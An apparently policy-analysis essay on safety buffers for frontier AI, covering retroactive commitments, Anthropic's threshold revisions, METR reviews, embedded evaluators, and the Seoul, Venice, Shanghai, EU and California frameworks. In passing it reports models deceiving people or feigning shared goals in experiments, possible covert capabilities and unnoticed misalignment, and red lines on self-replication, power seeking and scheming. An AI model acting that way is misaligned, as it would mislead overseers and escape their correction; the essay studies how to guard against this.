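A company that keeps revising its thresholds may gradually come to accept something it would once have refused. One proposed remedy is a retroactive if-then commitment, in which the company asks what it would have promised a few years ago and then acts as though it had made that promise.

Someone writing in 2020 might have called for a pause as soon as an AI model seemed to deceive people or pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have since done such things, at least in experiments. Nobody agrees on the right safeguards, so under one proposal companies would stop development until safety researchers agreed on some and the companies had put them in place. Although nobody committed to the 2020 condition, the proposal in effect adds a buffer to it. Companies would pause even if a model only nearly met the condition, because the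 aim is to act when a model might be dangerous.

One could reply that people knew less in 2020 and that thresholds should improve with knowledge. Anthropic's 2023 trigger for autonomy supports this, if the company was right to conclude a year later that those skills did not call for ASL-3. Deception may be a similar case, since an author in 2020 could hardly have known how to compare a model that deceives in a contrived experiment with one that does so in ordinary use. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues at length that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that nobody has noticed. It also concedes that the models' covert capabilities might be stronger than the company believes and might change suddenly with scale. The author from 2020 might accept this argument, or might be alarmed that a company was making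 it about its own products.

Anyone who writes a retroactive commitment today also knows which conditions models have already met, and can pick the ones that would require a pause. Using documents that companies published avoids this problem. One could ask, for example, whether Mythos 5 met the weapons threshold as Anthropic worded it in February, or whether the July models met the research threshold as it stood before July 8.

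A company shouldn't have to keep a rule's old wording if it has learned something about the danger, but it should be able to say what it learned and why the people who wrote the earlier rule would have agreed with the change. Anthropic did some of this in July, when it described a situation that its definition had handled badly. Its changelog entry for the weapons threshold is a single clause, though the company returned to the subject in its August report. An explanation that mentioned only the cost or difficulty of the safeguards would not be enough, because neither changes how dangerous a model is.

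### Taking some of the judgement away from the company

A developer could publish its tests, passing scores and method of interpretation before it sees any results. This would remove much of its freedom in choosing tests and interpreting results. Anthropic tried a version of this in 2023 and found that its tests went out of date too quickly. As a workable compromise, a developer could change its rules but report each result under both the old rule and the new one for the next few models. This would take little extra work, and outsiders could see whether a revision had changed the conclusion. It would help less with measures such as the pace of research, which has no agreed metric, although a company could still commit to its data and method in advance.

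Outside reviewers can challenge a company's interpretation after the fact. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February report, said that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. In May, METR (2026) published an updated review alongside the original and expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly. So a review can at least make a company argue its case better.

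However, reviews have come late. The August report described models as of a particular date, and METR published its two reviews of the report 97 and 113 days after that date. If capability doubles every four months, it would almost double during the longer delay. Anthropic's policy asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report. That would help, but reviewers would still be judging a decision the company had already made.

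Anthropic has also had some control over what reviewers publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For the November review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the company's redactions in METR's wider report on the speed-up made it harder for others to check. He still defended them, partly because the details were commercially sensitive.

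The Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand a review even when the policy does not require one. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust had not done so for the August report. Thezvi thought it should next time.

Embedded evaluators could see much more because they work inside the company as it makes decisions. They could notice which tests a team considered and dropped, or hear about a planned change to a threshold before it took effect. Amodei committed Anthropic to such evaluators on September 12, 2026, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic has since said it is giving six METR employees much the same access to its premises and researchers as its own staff have.

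METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic were a separate project, but they give some idea of what this kind of access can achieve. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's access had limits, but that Anthropic shared far more than expected, including test scores for three unreleased models. Those scores were among the main evidence for the speed-up.

Independence is harder to secure than access. Anthropic's policy bars formal reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to anyone there, and it warns against using teams whose success depends entirely on continuing to work with AI companies. Critics quoted by Mother Jones doubt that METR can act as a check on Anthropic while it relies on the company's cooperation. The field is also small, so personal ties can disqualify qualified reviewers. Cotra, for example, is married to Paul Christiano, who sits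 on OpenAI's board, so a similar rule at OpenAI would bar her from reviewing that company.

An embedded evaluator can tell the company, and perhaps the public, that a model has met a trigger, but can't make the company act. Mother Jones compares these arrangements to bank examination, but bank examiners don't depend on a bank's goodwill for access. In his November essay, Amodei called for a law that would require embedded evaluators and let regulators block a release, or even internal training, if they found the risk unacceptable.

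## Buffers required by codes and laws

Most official texts on advanced AI require developers to name the level of risk or capability at which a model becomes unacceptable. Far fewer require them to act before a model reaches that level. The European Union's Code of Practice goes furthest, but it is voluntary.

### Seoul and Venice

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to assess whether a model had breached them, "including monitoring how close a model or system is to such a breach". The full text is in AGORA's archive of AI policy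 documents, under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

A developer that monitors how close a model is to a threshold has the information it needs to act early, but the commitments don't specify any early action. The companies agreed to set out processes for when risks "meet or exceed" a threshold, so a company could watch a model approach one for six months, do nothing, and still keep its promise to monitor. But the companies also promised to keep risks within the thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't. Keeping that promise is hard without starting early when safeguards take months to build, so the commitments arguably imply some buffer, though each company decides how large it is.

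Closeness here also differs from the sixfold distance in Anthropic's first policy. A Seoul threshold can apply to the risk that remains after mitigation, so two companies with identical models may be at different distances from it. A company can move away from the threshold by improving its safeguards, and a newly published jailbreak can push it closer even if the model hasn't changed.

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks that twelve developers published after the summit. The median score was 18 percent, and a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54 percent. The commitments were often too vague for outsiders to predict a company's decisions or check whether it had complied. These scores cover whole frameworks, so they are only indirect evidence about buffers.

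In September 2024, scientists meeting in Venice proposed consequences for AI systems that come close to a red line. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) reports that Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the meeting, the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Participants in an earlier dialogue in Beijing had agreed on red lines, which Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* summarises as a ban on systems that can replicate, improve themselves, seek power or deceive their creators, or that enable people to build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks.

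The Venice statement, reproduced in AGORA's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), also called for "early-warning thresholds", capability levels at which a model may cross a red line or come close to it. A model below these thresholds would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above them would have to submit a safety case, which the scientists described as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. States could also require independent experts to approve the case before any further training or deployment.

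This resembles the positive case that Anthropic began to require of itself a month later, except that outsiders would judge it. It may be much harder to satisfy, since the same statement says that the science needed to control very advanced AI does not exist yet. If nobody can write a convincing safety case for a model above the early-warning threshold, development stops at that threshold and no developer may enter the buffer. The proposal also depends on the limited tests below the threshold being good enough to detect when a model passes it.

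### Yellow and red lines

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, built a similar pair of lines into a framework they published in 2025. The yellow line is an early warning and the red line marks intolerable risk, and together they separate three zones. In the green zone, a developer can release a model as usual and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, the developer strengthens its safeguards and controls deployment. In the red zone, it suspends development, deployment or both.

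In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the laboratory tested models that were recent as of mid-2025, and none crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone, between the yellow and red lines, for persuasion because they influenced people effectively. None had reached the yellow line for cyberattacks. Only certain reasoning models were in the yellow zone for self-replication and scheming. The laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

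Once a warning applies to most models, as with Google DeepMind's cyber alert, it no longer helps a developer tell which model needs attention first. But the yellow zone calls for safeguards as well as further assessment, so it can still reduce the risk from every model in it.

### Margins in the EU Code of Practice

The European Commission published the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI on July 10, 2025, to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models. The English text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

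The chapter concerns "systemic risks", large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Signatories must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, they define risk tiers, which must be measurable and based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be one that the model has not reached, so if a model reaches the highest tier, the developer has to define another. The developer therefore always has a next tier from which to measure the model's distance.

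Signatories then decide whether each risk is acceptable, and they must include a safety margin when they do. It has to allow for three kinds of uncertainty:

- changes in the sources of risk, such as gains in capability after the assessment;
- weaknesses in the assessment, such as poor elicitation, or errors in similar assessments in the past;
- safeguards that work less well than expected, for instance because someone gets around them.

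The first two correspond to terms in the inequality for the size of a buffer. The third is new, because the inequality leaves out the chance that safeguards fail once installed. Considering past accuracy is also useful, because a developer that has repeatedly found its models more capable than its tests indicated can use the size of those errors to set its next margin.

The margin applies to risk, which may not rise in proportion to capability. Suppose a developer will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe per year and estimates the current chance at 1 in 4,000, which gives it a fourfold margin. If the true risk is twice the estimate and new tools double it again, the risk reaches the limit. A jailbreak that doubles it once more would bring it to 1 in 500, twice the limit. Signatories don't have to use numbers like these. They may use ratings such as "moderate", and it is much harder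 to say what a sufficient margin below "moderate" would be.

The Code's clearest duty to act early is in its rules on whether to proceed. Signatories must take measures if a model's risks are unacceptable, or if they are "reasonably foreseeable to be soon not determined to be acceptable". These measures include restricting or withdrawing the model, adding safeguards and repeating the assessment. Before signatories continue developing, selling or using the model, they must ensure that its risks are acceptable and will remain so. Taken at face value, this is a buffer triggered by a forecast, but the Code does not define "soon". A one-month warning is too short for a safeguard that takes a year to build, so a sensible reading would make "soon" at least as long as the lead time.

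### Forecasts and new assessments

Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys or forecasts made with other companies. They must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

Suppose a developer estimates a 10 percent chance of reaching the next tier within six months and a 50 percent chance within a year, and needs nine months to prepare its safeguards. The chance that it reaches the tier before the safeguards are ready is between 10 and 50 percent. In the earlier cost example, acting was worthwhile above 5 percent, so this developer should start preparing them now.

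The framework must also describe the safeguards needed once a model reaches each tier, but these provisions do not require the developer to say how long those safeguards would take to build. The EU's AI Office, which receives the framework, could learn that a tier is probably nine months away without learning that the safeguards would take twelve months to build. The developer's report on each model helps somewhat, since it must outline the developer's plans for improving the model over the next six months and the new safeguards the developer intends to add.

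Signatories set a goal for weight security based on the "current and expected capabilities" of their models. The goal must cover at least the threats from insiders and from a non-state group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. Because the goal depends on expected capabilities, a signatory can't justify weak security just by showing that its present model is harmless. But it may introduce the measures in stages as models improve, so it again partly chooses the timing.

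Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests at "trigger points", the Code's term for occasions such as a date, an amount of training compute or a stage of development. Reaching a trigger point does not automatically put any safeguard into effect. The developer chooses the trigger points and justifies them. One option is an increase in the computation a model uses to answer, which can make it more capable without further training.

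A full assessment is due before a model goes on the market, and again whenever there are reasonable grounds to think that the case for its safety no longer holds. The Code's examples of such grounds include:

- a condition that the developer had said in advance would undermine its case;
- a material change in the model's abilities or use, including one that has not happened yet but will;
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one;
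- better test methods, or evidence that the old tests do not reflect real use.

The first is effectively a small if-then commitment. In its report on the model, the developer must list the foreseeable conditions under which its case would fail, so it can't easily treat them as irrelevant later. The third can apply across companies, because a "similar" model may belong to a competitor. An incident like the break-in at Hugging Face could therefore require other developers to look again at their own models. When a developer deliberately changes a model, it must complete the new assessment before customers get the changed version. Signatories must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

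### What the AI Act makes binding

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models, including with fines. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission explains that the safety chapter applies only to this small group and gives them one way to show that they comply, though they can choose another. The duty to mitigate risk is binding, but the chapter's detailed provisions on safety margins and forecasts are voluntary. A regulator could still argue that a provider with no margin had failed to mitigate the risk adequately.

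The Act itself contains one duty that can take effect in advance. As Pistillo and Stix point out, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for systemic risk or "it becomes known that it will be met". The Act presumes that a model meets the condition if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. A developer that has planned a larger run may have to notify the Commission before the run is over. If it has signed the Code, it then has four weeks to finalise its safety framework.

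This gives regulators some lead time, but the compute threshold is a poor indicator of danger. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with the Code, the chairs who led the drafting cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, although they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies.

### California's SB 53

California's law on frontier AI, signed in September 2025, lets developers decide whether to have a buffer. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law applies to developers that have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how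 it applies safeguards based on the results of its assessments. These "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", so a developer can add an early-warning tier, but these provisions do not require it to do so or to act before a model reaches a threshold.

A developer that writes a buffer into its framework must follow it, and can face civil penalties if it doesn't. This strengthens promises that used to depend on the company's word. It may also discourage precise promises, because a company takes much less legal risk by promising to act when it judges a model "sufficiently" close to danger than by promising to act at a stated score, where a violation can be proved.

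The developer can also change the framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A developer that revised a threshold shortly before a launch, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, could therefore release the model first and justify the new threshold afterwards, within the 30 days. Outsiders would at least get a reason, which they could compare with the old wording.

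California gets some information before a release. Large developers must send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. Incident reports mostly come later. A theft of model weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury, which could happen long after the theft. Under the EU Code, signatories report a serious breach of this kind within five days of learning that their model was involved, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

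### The size and the test

None of these texts sets the size of the buffer. The EU Code comes closest, but it requires only that a margin be "appropriate" for the risk, so one signatory could defend a twofold margin and another a tenfold one.

A fixed buffer size would be hard to justify. Engineers can require a rope to hold several times its working load because they can pull samples until they break, but developers have no comparable test of how close a model is to a dangerous capability. A regulator could instead require the expected warning time to exceed the developer's lead time, which is how long it needs to build its safeguards. Signatories of the Code already supply the forecast this would require, so they would mainly need to add an estimate of the lead time for each safeguard.

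None of the codes or laws specifies which tests developers must use, either. Signatories of the Code must use "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations, but its examples range from sets of questions to trials with human participants. Two developers could therefore adopt identical tiers and still place the same model in different ones.

The AI Office can look for such differences because signatories must send it their test results, a description of their methods, samples of the models' answers and details of their safety margins. They need only publish summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The office therefore needs experts who can tell whether a margin is adequate. In July 2025, the chairs wrote that it had too few staff and nobody assigned to track developments at the frontier. They recommended expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people and creating a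 separate team for technical foresight.
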